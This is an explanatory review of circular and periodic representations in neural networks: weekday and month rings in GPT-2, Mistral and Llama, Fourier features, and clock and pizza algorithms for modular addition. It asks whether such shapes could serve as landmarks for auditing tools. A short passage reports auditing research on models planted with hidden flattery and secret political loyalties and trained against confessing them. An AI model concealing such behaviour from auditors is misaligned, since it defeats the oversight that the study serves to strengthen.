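# Circular and periodic representations that recur across language models, and their use as landmarks for auditing tools

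## What does it mean for a model to place days or numbers on a circle?

In a circular representation, a neural network arranges the values of a repeating concept, such as the seven days of the week, in order around a ring. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found such rings for days and months in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, language models from three different companies. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three models store numbers partly in a repeating form. These shapes formed during training without anyone designing them. This raises the questions of why separate networks arrive at the same shape, and whether researchers studying an unfamiliar model can make use of a shape that is probably there.

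### From text to vectors

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or numerals from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of "Two days from Monday is" can include information from both "Two" and "Monday". A feed-forward block, also called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

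Neither block overwrites what it receives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of language models, write the update as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so it produces 32 activations for the word "Monday" in a sentence, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

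### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a model encodes in its activations. On the most common view, the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more of the feature it carries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses cats as an example. Inputs about different cats produce activations far along the directions for "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so these activations are near one another.

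The linear representation hypothesis owes much to the word vectors of the 2010s, in which the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also point out that it covers two different claims. The strong claim is that all features are directions, which one good counterexample would refute. The weak claim is that only some features are directions, which can't be refuted because a defender can always exclude a feature that doesn't fit. They list the weekday circle among the counterexamples to the strong claim.

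### Seven days on a ring

The days of the week cannot be placed along a single direction so that each day lies one step from the next, Sunday and Monday included. If Monday is at 0, Tuesday at 1, and so on up to Sunday at 6, then Sunday lies six steps from Monday, although only one day separates them. Other arrangements fail too, because equal steps that all go the same way never return to Monday, and a step that turns back lands on a position that another day already occupies.

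A second direction solves this problem because the days can then be placed on a circle. A full turn is 360 degrees, so seven evenly spaced days are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart. If Monday is at 0 degrees, then Tuesday is at 51.4, Wednesday at 102.9, Thursday at 154.3, Friday at 205.7, Saturday at 257.1 and Sunday at 308.6. One more step returns to Monday. On a circle of radius 1, adjacent days are all 0.87 apart, including Sunday and Monday.

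The circle also makes calendar arithmetic simple. "Three days after" is a turn of 3 × 51.4 = 154.3 degrees. Friday's 205.7 plus 154.3 comes to 360, which is Monday. The same turn gives the right answer from any starting day, whereas on the line "add three" takes Friday (4) to 7, a value that belongs to no day, and a further rule has to subtract 7. In coordinates, a day at angle θ sits at (cos θ, sin θ), and a turn by φ moves it to

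(cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ, sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ).

For a fixed φ, this only requires multiplying the two coordinates by constants and adding the results, which a network can do easily. But a model that could calculate this way may not do so. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B has the weekday circle but answers such questions by ordinary base-10 addition.

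Under a definition from Engels and colleagues, a circle is a single two-dimensional feature, not two one-dimensional features side by side. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second. The circle of weekdays splits in neither way. For example, a cosine of −0.22 leaves only two possibilities for the sine, 0.97 (Wednesday) and −0.97 (Saturday), so the coordinates are far from independent. The circle contradicts the claim that one dimension is always enough for a feature, but it is still "linear" in the looser sense that it lies in a flat plane from which a linear map can read both coordinates.

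Researchers call such a shape a manifold, meaning a low-dimensional shape on or near which the activations for one concept lie. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports curved arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours, but calls the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope". A mathematical circle is continuous, but a week has only seven days, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) concludes that weekday activations behave more like seven separate states than like a continuous ring.

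### Periods and Fourier features

Numbers do not come round again as days do, but their last digits do. Count upwards and the last digit returns to its start after ten steps; this number of steps is the period, written T. A circle with T = 10 gives each unit a turn of 36 degrees, which puts 7, 17 and 27 all at 252 degrees. The general recipe encodes a number n as the pair

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

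and the pair of directions that holds these two values is a Fourier feature, after the mathematician Joseph Fourier, who built functions out of sines and cosines. The weekday circle follows the same recipe with T = 7.

Addition is again a rotation. Adding 5 to 7 means starting at 252 degrees and turning by 180. The result, 432 degrees, is the same angle as 72 degrees, the position of 2, which is the last digit of 12. The tens digit is lost, but a model can keep it by using several Fourier features with different periods. A circle with T = 100 turns by only 3.6 degrees per unit, so 7 and 17 have different positions, while a circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark remark that such periods seem strange at first but suit the base-10 notation people use.

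### How to look for a circle

Researchers can't spot a ring by reading vectors of 4,096 numbers, so they use tools such as principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. If a researcher plots the activations for the weekdays along two of these directions, a prominent ring is visible. PCA has no access to the labels, so calendar order around the ring is some evidence that the arrangement isn't due to chance, because seven points can be arranged around a ring in 360 different orders, ignoring where it starts and which way it runs. But large variation along a direction doesn't prove that the direction is important to the model.

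A linear probe is trained on labels: the researcher collects activations from one layer, labels each with the correct answer, and fits a linear map from activation to answer without changing the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. For a circular probe, the target is a point on the unit circle, so day number α should map to (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which property it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues describe a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black against white discs were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues also stress that a successful probe shows that an activation contains the information, not that the model uses it.

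A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and no concept chosen beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation x as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

with nearly all the weights z at zero. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the use of too many dictionary entries. For Llama 3 8B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 131,072 entries, 32 for each dimension of the activation. The hope is that each entry matches one feature that a person can understand. Since an entry is a single direction, though, a circle has to be shared out among several of them.

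Activation patching tests whether a model uses a representation. A researcher takes all or part of an activation from one run of the model, inserts it into another run, and watches the output. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which a model links the Space Needle to Seattle. The experimenters added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" until "Seattle" became an unlikely answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time. If restoring an activation brought "Seattle" back, that activation carried the fact. To test a circle, a researcher can move only the point in the plane, from Monday's position to Friday's, and check whether the answer shifts by four days.

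### Why a known shape might be useful

Auditors use these instruments to examine a model for hidden or unintended behaviour before others rely on it. Their tools include probes, SAEs and steering vectors, which are vectors that researchers add to the activations to shift the output. A tool that works on one model may do little on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested several steering methods on models that the original papers had not covered. One of them, DoLa, contrasts late layers with earlier ones to make answers more truthful. On a truthfulness test, it raised the first Llama 7B's score from 0.26 to 0.32, left Llama 3 8B's unchanged, and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 0.44 to 0.39.

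Even two copies of the same base model can differ in this way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and had an AI agent try to find them. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had gone through the milder of two kinds of training against confession. For these models, tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate was near 34% with or without the tools.

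The researchers noticed these disappointing results because they already knew the right answers, but an auditor of a new model doesn't know them. If the tool finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the tool may not work on that model, and the usual quality scores don't always show which. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen and trained four designs of SAE on them. In the more realistic version of the test, all four explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally pass as a decent result, but three of them had recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

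Laboratories guard against this with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should detect. The weekday circle, or the T = 10 circle for numbers, might serve as a positive control in a language model. It might also help a researcher align the directions of an unfamiliar model with those of a familiar one. A structure that serves as a reference point in either way is a landmark. A landmark would have to meet four conditions.

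1. It recurs. The structure has to be present in models that nobody has looked at yet, whatever their size, developer or training data. Lee and colleagues warn that evidence about one model's representations guarantees nothing about another's, so only a count across many models can establish this.

2. A researcher can find it without prior knowledge of the model. Weekdays do well here, since their names and order are common knowledge and any model that reads English will take a prompt with "Monday" in it. The layer and the plane are still unknown, and the search for them should follow a rule fixed in advance.

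3. A researcher can tell it from an artefact of the analysis. This is harder than it sounds. Given one activation of 4,096 numbers for each day, a linear probe can almost always send the seven vectors exactly to seven places on a circle, in calendar order or in any other order one cares to name. Engels and colleagues cut the activations down to five principal components before they fitted their probe, to avoid this kind of overfitting.

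4. Success on it says something about the cases an auditor cares about. Weekdays are common, harmless and openly named in the text, and a secret loyalty is none of these things. The SAEs in the artificial test recovered almost exclusively the features that occurred most often. A tool with the same bias could find the weekday circle without difficulty and miss the rare feature that the auditor was looking for.

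## Why do small networks trained on modular addition form circles?

Modular addition, written a + b mod p, gives the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12 it works like a clock face, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Small networks trained on this task often arrange the numbers from 0 to p − 1 on circles. Researchers understand these circles far better than the ones in language models because they can check every weight of such a small network against the whole addition table.

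The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. It starts with a random vector for each one, called an embedding, and nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Any order in the trained embeddings has to come from the addition table.

Networks trained on such tables can fit their training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on unseen ones, then reach perfect accuracy on the unseen ones much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described this late improvement in *Grokking* and named it grokking. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) reported circular embeddings in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network does with the circles in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

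Their main network is a one-layer transformer that represents each token with 128 numbers. It has four attention heads (separate units within the attention block) and 512 neurons in the MLP. The input is "a b =", and at the equals sign the network gives a logit to each possible answer. With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right. Accuracy on the rest stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training set, then rose to nearly 100%.

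### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotating. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later named this procedure the clock algorithm. It has three steps.

1. The embedding stores a as a Fourier feature, (cos A, sin A) with A = 2πka/p, and stores b in the same way with B = 2πkb/p. The whole number k is the frequency. It counts how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to 0, so the period is T = p/k.

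2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two pairs into cos(A + B) and sin(A + B). They use the angle-addition identities, the same formulas that turn a weekday by a fixed angle.

3. For each candidate answer c, at angle C, the output weights compute

   logit(c) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

   This is largest when C matches A + B, which makes the right answer the winner.

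Take p = 7, k = 1 and the sum 5 + 4, whose answer is 2. The numbers 0 to 6 stand where Monday to Sunday stood, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, or (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 at 205.7 degrees, or (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The logit for 2 is then 1, but the logits for its neighbours 1 and 3 are 0.62, which isn't far behind. More circles widen the gap:

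| Candidate c | k = 1 only | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The cosines all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. With p = 113, a single cosine can score a wrong answer almost as high as the correct one. The frequency k = 14 has a period of 113/14 = 8.07, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 against the correct answer's 1. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines gives it a total of about 0.01, against 2 for the correct answer.

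Step 2 is harder for a network than turning a weekday by a fixed angle, because both numbers vary. The network has to multiply one input by another, and a layer that only takes weighted sums can't do that. Attention can, because it multiplies the vector at one position by a weight that depends on the tokens. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads formed such products, each for a single frequency. The other two mostly enlarged the embeddings.

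### Evidence that the network uses its circles

A network could have circular embeddings and compute its answers some other way, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the waves at every stage. With p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, since k and 113 − k give the same circle in opposite directions. Six of them were noticeably present in the embeddings, and the later stages used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

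They then removed parts of the computation, which is called ablation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly increased the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful. When they removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the neurons feed the output, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

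*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) added a control to this kind of test. In networks trained with p = 31, removing the strongest input frequencies always reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of randomly chosen ones. This held for all five random seeds, which set a network's starting weights, and for both learning rules compared.

### From memorising to rotating

A network can fit its training examples by memorising them, without forming a circle, and this one did so at first. To track the change, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures, computed from the network's internals during training. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the five final frequencies in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing those five frequencies.

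For the first 1,400 passes, the ordinary training loss and the excluded loss both fell, so the network was fitting its examples without the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary losses hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was increasingly relying on its circles, though its accuracy on new sums remained poor. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the memorised material disappeared and accuracy on unseen sums jumped, well after the circles had formed.

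One limitation of these measures, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Someone who didn't already know the five frequencies could not have computed the measures at pass 5,000, although Nanda and colleagues note that one could test all 56 frequencies in turn.

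They speculate that the network switches from memorising examples to using a rotation because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step of training. A memorised solution needs more weight for each additional example, whereas a rotation needs the same amount however many examples there are. Past a certain amount of data, the rotation needs less weight than memorisation, so weight decay pushes the network towards it.

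The other training runs fit this account fairly well. With 60% or more of the table to learn from, networks generalised without a memorising phase. The same happened with p = 401, where 30% of the table is over 48,000 sums. With p = 53, where there are few sums to memorise, networks didn't generalise until the researchers made weight decay five times as strong. With no weight decay, the main network never grokked, though dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports that Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between the two solutions, and used this idea to predict two further training effects, which they then confirmed.

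### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when a network can't use attention to multiply. They trained transformers with p = 59, some with standard attention and some with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the tokens are. Both kinds learned the task and had circular embeddings, but the networks with constant attention computed the answer differently, using what the researchers called the pizza algorithm.

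It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Averaging needs no multiplication of inputs, and a standard identity gives the midpoint as

cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

The second bracket depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. With p = 7 and k = 1, four pairs add up to 2 modulo 7. The midpoints of (1, 1) and (0, 2) lie at 51.4 degrees, at distances of 1 and 0.62 from the centre. Those of (4, 5) and (3, 6) lie directly opposite, at 231.4 degrees, at distances of 0.90 and 0.22. Each sum has its own line, and these lines cut the disc into the slices that give the method its name.

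Next, the network has to treat opposite ends of a line as the same answer. Doubling the angle achieves this: twice 51.4 and twice 231.4 are both 102.9 degrees after whole turns, and 102.9 is again the position of 2. The network approximates the doubling with absolute values, using the fact that

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Absolute values are easy for an MLP of the usual kind. Its neurons, known as ReLUs, pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so one neuron that receives x and another that receives −x add up to |x|. The resulting logits are approximately

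logit(c) = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

This is the clock formula with an extra factor in front, which is a weakness because it shrinks the correct answer's logit when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The pair (1, 1) gets the full logit of 1 for its correct answer, but (3, 6) gets only 0.22 because its midpoint is close to the centre. On a circle of 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoints exactly at the centre, so no method could tell them apart from their midpoints alone.

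Using several circles solves this problem. On a second circle with k = 2, the numbers 3 and 6 are only 51.4 degrees apart and the factor is 0.90. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of one constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. A clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

### Telling a clock from a pizza

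The two algorithms start from the same circles in the embeddings. To tell them apart, Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements of the computation that follows.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. A pizza network uses only the average of the embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. In a clock network, the effect of changing either embedding depends on the other. The researchers' example networks scored 99.37% (pizza) and 33.36% (clock).

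Distance irrelevance tests for the extra factor in the pizza formula, which depends on a − b. It is the typical spread of the correct answers' logits among inputs with the same a − b, divided by the spread of all the correct answers' logits. The ratio is low when a − b determines the logit, as it does in a pizza. It was 0.17 for the pizza example and 0.85 for the clock. The pizza formula also fit the pizza network's logits better. For single circles isolated in that network, it explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

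Mixing constant and ordinary attention in different proportions also moved networks gradually from one algorithm to the other. With little ordinary attention, the circular networks used the pizza algorithm, and above a certain proportion they used the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched at a higher proportion. So a minor architectural decision changes how the network calculates, though the difference wouldn't be visible in its embeddings or accuracy.

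### What recurs between training runs?

The exact frequencies don't. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, list four more for the same modulus of 113. These are the frequencies that each of the nine settled on:

| Run | Nanda and colleagues | Chughtai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
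| 1 | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 40, 44, 53 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 11, 12, 18 |
| 5 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | |

No frequency appeared in more than three of the nine networks. Together the networks used 26 of the 56 frequencies, which is the number expected if each network's frequencies were selected at random.

When the modulus p is prime, there is no reason for a network that starts with arbitrary symbols to favor one non-zero frequency over another, because multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any such frequency into any other and keeps true sums true. For example, multiplying by 3 mod 7 turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 3 + 6 = 2. A circle with frequency 1 under the new labels has frequency 3 under the old ones. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, count 12,656 ways to relabel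 the numbers mod 113 without disturbing addition, including shifts. The choice of frequencies also doesn't affect whether the method works. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can add modulo an odd prime using any prescribed non-zero frequencies, with a probability of success that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

The argument is weaker when p is not prime, because the symmetry between frequencies is then incomplete. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks with p = 66 and found that they more often learned frequencies that share a factor with 66, so some frequencies do recur.

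Riemenschneider and Frank trained transformers on modular addition, each in two "languages" that had no tokens in common. The answers in both languages occupied almost the same few dimensions of the residual stream, but the average cosine similarity between the same number in the two languages was only 0.015 over 20 trained models. The similarity rose to 0.843 when they added a second task, giving the larger of two numbers, which fixes the order of the numbers and rules out every relabelling. Aligning two sets of representations by means of a circle therefore requires matching the numbers within the plane as well as finding the plane.

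Whether networks form circles is less settled than the table suggests. Nanda and colleagues found a version of the clock algorithm in every network they examined that had trained with weight decay and generalised, including two-layer networks and networks trained with other prime moduli. Zhong and colleagues, who varied attention and width much more, classed only 34.31% of their successful one-layer networks as circular. The shares for networks with two, three and four layers were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. Some of the other networks had embeddings on a line or on a looping curve in three dimensions. Part of the gap may come from a strict test, under which a network counts as circular only if each of the first four principal components is an almost pure wave of one frequency. An embedding made entirely of waves would fail if one component mixed two frequencies. Still, the shares are too low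 to assume that a network trained on modular addition will form a circle, even though the task seems well suited to one.

### How many circles?

The number of frequencies varies much less than the frequencies themselves. It was between three and five in all nine runs, and a theorem by McCracken and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies and scores each answer by adding up their cosines, so that the correct answer scores m. For p = 113, the theorem implies that four frequencies are enough for an even chance that every wrong answer scores below the correct one by more than a tenth of m. The number required grows only with the logarithm of p, and the number in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve as the researchers increased p.

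Another type of network uses far more frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network of 512 ReLU neurons trained with p = 23, in which each neuron carried a single frequency and together they covered all 11 possible frequencies. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for such cases. The margin is the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one, and regularised training tends to favour a large margin for a given size of weights. According to McCracken and colleagues' account of the proof, the solution that uses every frequency has the largest possible margin. In the small example with p = 7, the gap also grows with the number of circles, from 0.38 with one to 1.60 with two and 3.50 with all three.

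The theory explains why waves appear, but it predicts that networks learn every frequency, and transformers learn only a handful. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings do learn all the frequencies. Adding either a layer or trainable embeddings sharply reduces the number, but they say they don't know why.

### One algorithm or several?

By 2023, researchers had found clocks, pizzas and non-circular solutions on this single task, and a universal account looked unlikely. McCracken and colleagues argue that the circular solutions are versions of a single scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Under the original theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency acts like one division.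 With p = 66, the activation of a neuron of frequency 11 repeats exactly every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds to particular remainders on division by 6. With p = 67, the activation repeats every 6.09 numbers, so the set of numbers the neuron responds to is only roughly regular. Together, the frequencies narrow the candidates to one.

In support, they fitted simple waves to the neurons of clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs with up to four layers. One wave per neuron fit closely in every network's first layer, and the networks generally stayed accurate when the fitted waves replaced the neurons. Later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further by studying all the neurons that share a frequency as a group, across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that networks with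 constant and with trainable attention have equivalent representations and implement the same algorithm.

The two papers share several authors, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other. Neither overturns Zhong and colleagues' measurements. A network with a gradient symmetricity of 99% responds to its inputs differently from one with 33%, whatever they are called, and McCracken and colleagues allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. Much of the disagreement is over how similar two networks must be to count as using the same algorithm. A researcher can treat clocks and pizzas as one family when deciding what kind of structure to look for, but needs the details of the circuit to predict the effect of editing an activation halfway through the computation.

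Attempts to extend the idea beyond addition have had mixed results. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn any group operation, such as combining two reorderings of a list, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. For modular addition, these matrices would be rotations of a circle. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and others later analyzed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting the elements into subsets. McCracken and colleagues consider this mechanism related to their own scheme, but they have not tested the groups that lie between modular addition and reorderings.

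Modular multiplication shows that a researcher can miss a circle by assuming the wrong order for the numbers. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, studied transformers trained on modular polynomials. For multiplication, the network seemed to use all frequencies, unlike the sparse set that addition produces. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses the same operation with the numbers in another order. Mod 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If the numbers are placed round a circle in that order, multiplication becomes rotation. For example, 2 is two steps from 1 and 6 is three steps from 1, so their product is five steps from 1, at 5, which is 2 × 6 mod 7. A single wave in this order spreads over all frequencies when the numbers are put in counting order.

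### From addition tables to language models

Language models also have to handle things that repeat, so these experiments make it reasonable to expect circles in them too. We can't use the experiments to predict which frequencies a language model will learn, though. In addition mod 113, the frequencies vary between random seeds because all the numbers are interchangeable. Numbers in text have sizes and decimal digits, and weekdays have a fixed order and a weekend, so text could favour particular periods. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 in Llama's number representations suggest that it does.

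The toy networks are even less of a guide to the algorithm a language model uses. The clock and pizza algorithms share the same embeddings, and which one a network learned depended on its width and type of attention. Language models differ from these networks in depth, size and training data, and they have other ways to add, such as the base-10 method that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B.

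## How were circles of days and months found in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama?

Two studies from 2023 found repeating patterns inside language models, but neither pattern was a circle that represented a concept in the text. One examined token positions in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector to each token to mark its place in the prompt. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) plotted the vectors for all 1,024 positions. In GPT-2 small, three directions explained 90% of their variation, and the points formed a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. The helix was clear in eight of the nine versions of GPT-2 that Yedidia tried, and much weaker in GPT-2 XL. It can't serve as a landmark in Mistral 7B, which has no table of position vectors.

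In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, they trained an SAE on the vectors that these heads receive. The dictionary entry that mattered most for a number was usually the same for other numbers with the same last digit. The entry for 2 was also active for "February", "second" and "twelve". A linear probe trained to read the last digit of numerals was correct for 94 of 102 items from other sequences, including days and months.

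This code repeats with a period of 10 and uses ten separate directions instead of a plane. It therefore groups December, the twelfth month, with February, the second, rather than with neighbouring January. The calendar's cycles of 7 days and 12 months are missing.

### A test for two-dimensional features

Engels and colleagues searched for features that need more than one dimension. Two unrelated one-dimensional features would also spread activations over a plane, so the researchers needed a precise definition of irreducibility to tell these cases apart.

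Take a feature f whose values are short vectors. It is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two parts, Rf + c = (a, b), that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The parts are independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b. This is the separable case.
- The values fall into two groups that don't overlap, and in one of the groups b is constant, so that group has fewer dimensions than the whole. This is the mixture case.

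Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers also defined two indices that measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b, and the minimum is over all rotations. For a cloud of points in a plane, they turned the cloud through 1,000 angles and kept the lowest value. An index of 0 means that the feature splits into independent parts.

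For example, the weekdays could form a regular heptagon. Specifying one of seven equally common days takes log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. At most angles, every day has a different horizontal coordinate, so that coordinate also determines the vertical one, and I is the full 2.81 bits. I is lowest when one day lies on an axis and the other six form pairs that share a coordinate, but it is still 1.95 bits.

The mixture index is

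M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. In a plane, this amounts to finding the straight band that catches the largest share of the points. The researchers set ε to 0.1, so the band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. No such band can catch more than two corners of a heptagon, which gives an index of 2/7, or 0.29. By contrast, if two equally common features each had their own axis and were never active together, half the points would lie along one axis and the index would be at least 0.5.

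An irreducible feature should therefore have a high S and a low M. Both indices describe only how the points are distributed, so a feature could score well on both even if the model never uses it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Searching an autoencoder's dictionary

The indices can only assess a plane that somebody has already picked out, and an activation of 768 or 4,096 numbers contains endlessly many planes. To find candidates, Engels and colleagues started from a picture of the activation as a sum of small features:

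x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Here each f may have several dimensions, and each matrix V places it in its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. An SAE has to represent a circle with several dictionary entries. Two entries could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for every point, and training penalises active entries. An SAE with a large dictionary can reduce this penalty by placing many entries around the circle, so that only a few near a given point need to be active. Neighbouring entries then point in similar directions, so a researcher can group them by similarity.

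The team first tried this method on artificial data containing two circles in planes at right angles. They trained an SAE with 64 entries and sorted these into two clusters, which matched the two planes and recovered both circles almost exactly. The search in real models had four steps.

1. Group the dictionary entries by cosine similarity. For GPT-2 small, the researchers took about 25,000 entries from an existing SAE for layer 7 and divided them into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, a standard method that works from pairwise similarities. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs, each with 65,536 entries, which was too many for that method. They instead linked each entry to its two nearest neighbours and cut every link with a similarity below 0.5. Entries that remained connected formed a cluster, and layer 8 yielded about 2,700 of them.

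2. Rebuild the activations from one cluster at a time. The researchers ran the SAE on activations from text but added up only the entries in the chosen cluster, which removed most of what the model encoded about everything else. They skipped activations for which no entry in the cluster was active.

3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and project them onto pairs of adjacent components: first and second, second and third, and so on up to the fifth.

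4. Calculate the two indices in each of these planes, average them, and rank the clusters by S × (1 − M).

### What the search found

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the clusters for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in the right order. Among the 1,000 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th.

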